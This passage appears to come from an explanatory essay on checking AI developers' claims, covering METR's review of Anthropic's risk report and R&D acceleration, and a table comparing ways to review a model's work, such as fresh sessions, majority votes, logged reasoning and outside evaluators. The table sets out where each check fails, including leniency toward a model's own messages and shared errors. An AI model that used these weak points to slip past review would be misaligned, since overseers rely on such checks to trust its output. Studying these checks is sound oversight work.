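Anthropic has already allowed some outside review of related claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the company's August risk report. It had access to a private version and other internal data, and so to much of the evidence Anthropic had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but differed from Anthropic in thinking it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

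METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't confirm the 26% figure, which is the share of research that AI leads rather than the speed of research.

Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

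The payroll company could likewise give an outside auditor the other applications, the original instructions and access to the model. The rejected applicant would then have to rely on the auditor's account of personal files she can't see.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Obstacle it reduces | Obstacles left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, with the work pasted in as the user's text | Leniency towards the model's own messages | Missing information, shared errors, weak error-finding | One short session and the loss of background |
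| Majority vote of separate reviews | Weak error-finding, where false alarms vary between runs | Missing information, shared errors | Another session for each review |
| Open questions without the draft | Weak error-finding, especially copied mistakes | Missing information, shared errors | Many extra calls and the loss of some correct content |
| Hidden authorship | Leniency that depends on wording | Missing information, shared errors, weak error-finding | Changes to the text under review |
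| Logged reasoning | Missing information, where the model wrote it down | Unstated factors, leniency, shared errors | Storage, and a model whose reasoning the company can keep |
| Model from another family | Leniency, and some shared errors | Missing information, errors common to both models | A second supplier, and often the loss of the reasoning |
| Altered inputs | Missing information about how the process treats a feature | The cause of any one decision, errors that affect both versions | Hundreds or thousands of runs with the original set-up |
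| Outside evaluator with internal access | Leniency and missing information | Whatever the company withholds, and errors the evaluator misses | Staff time, and confidential data that readers can't check |
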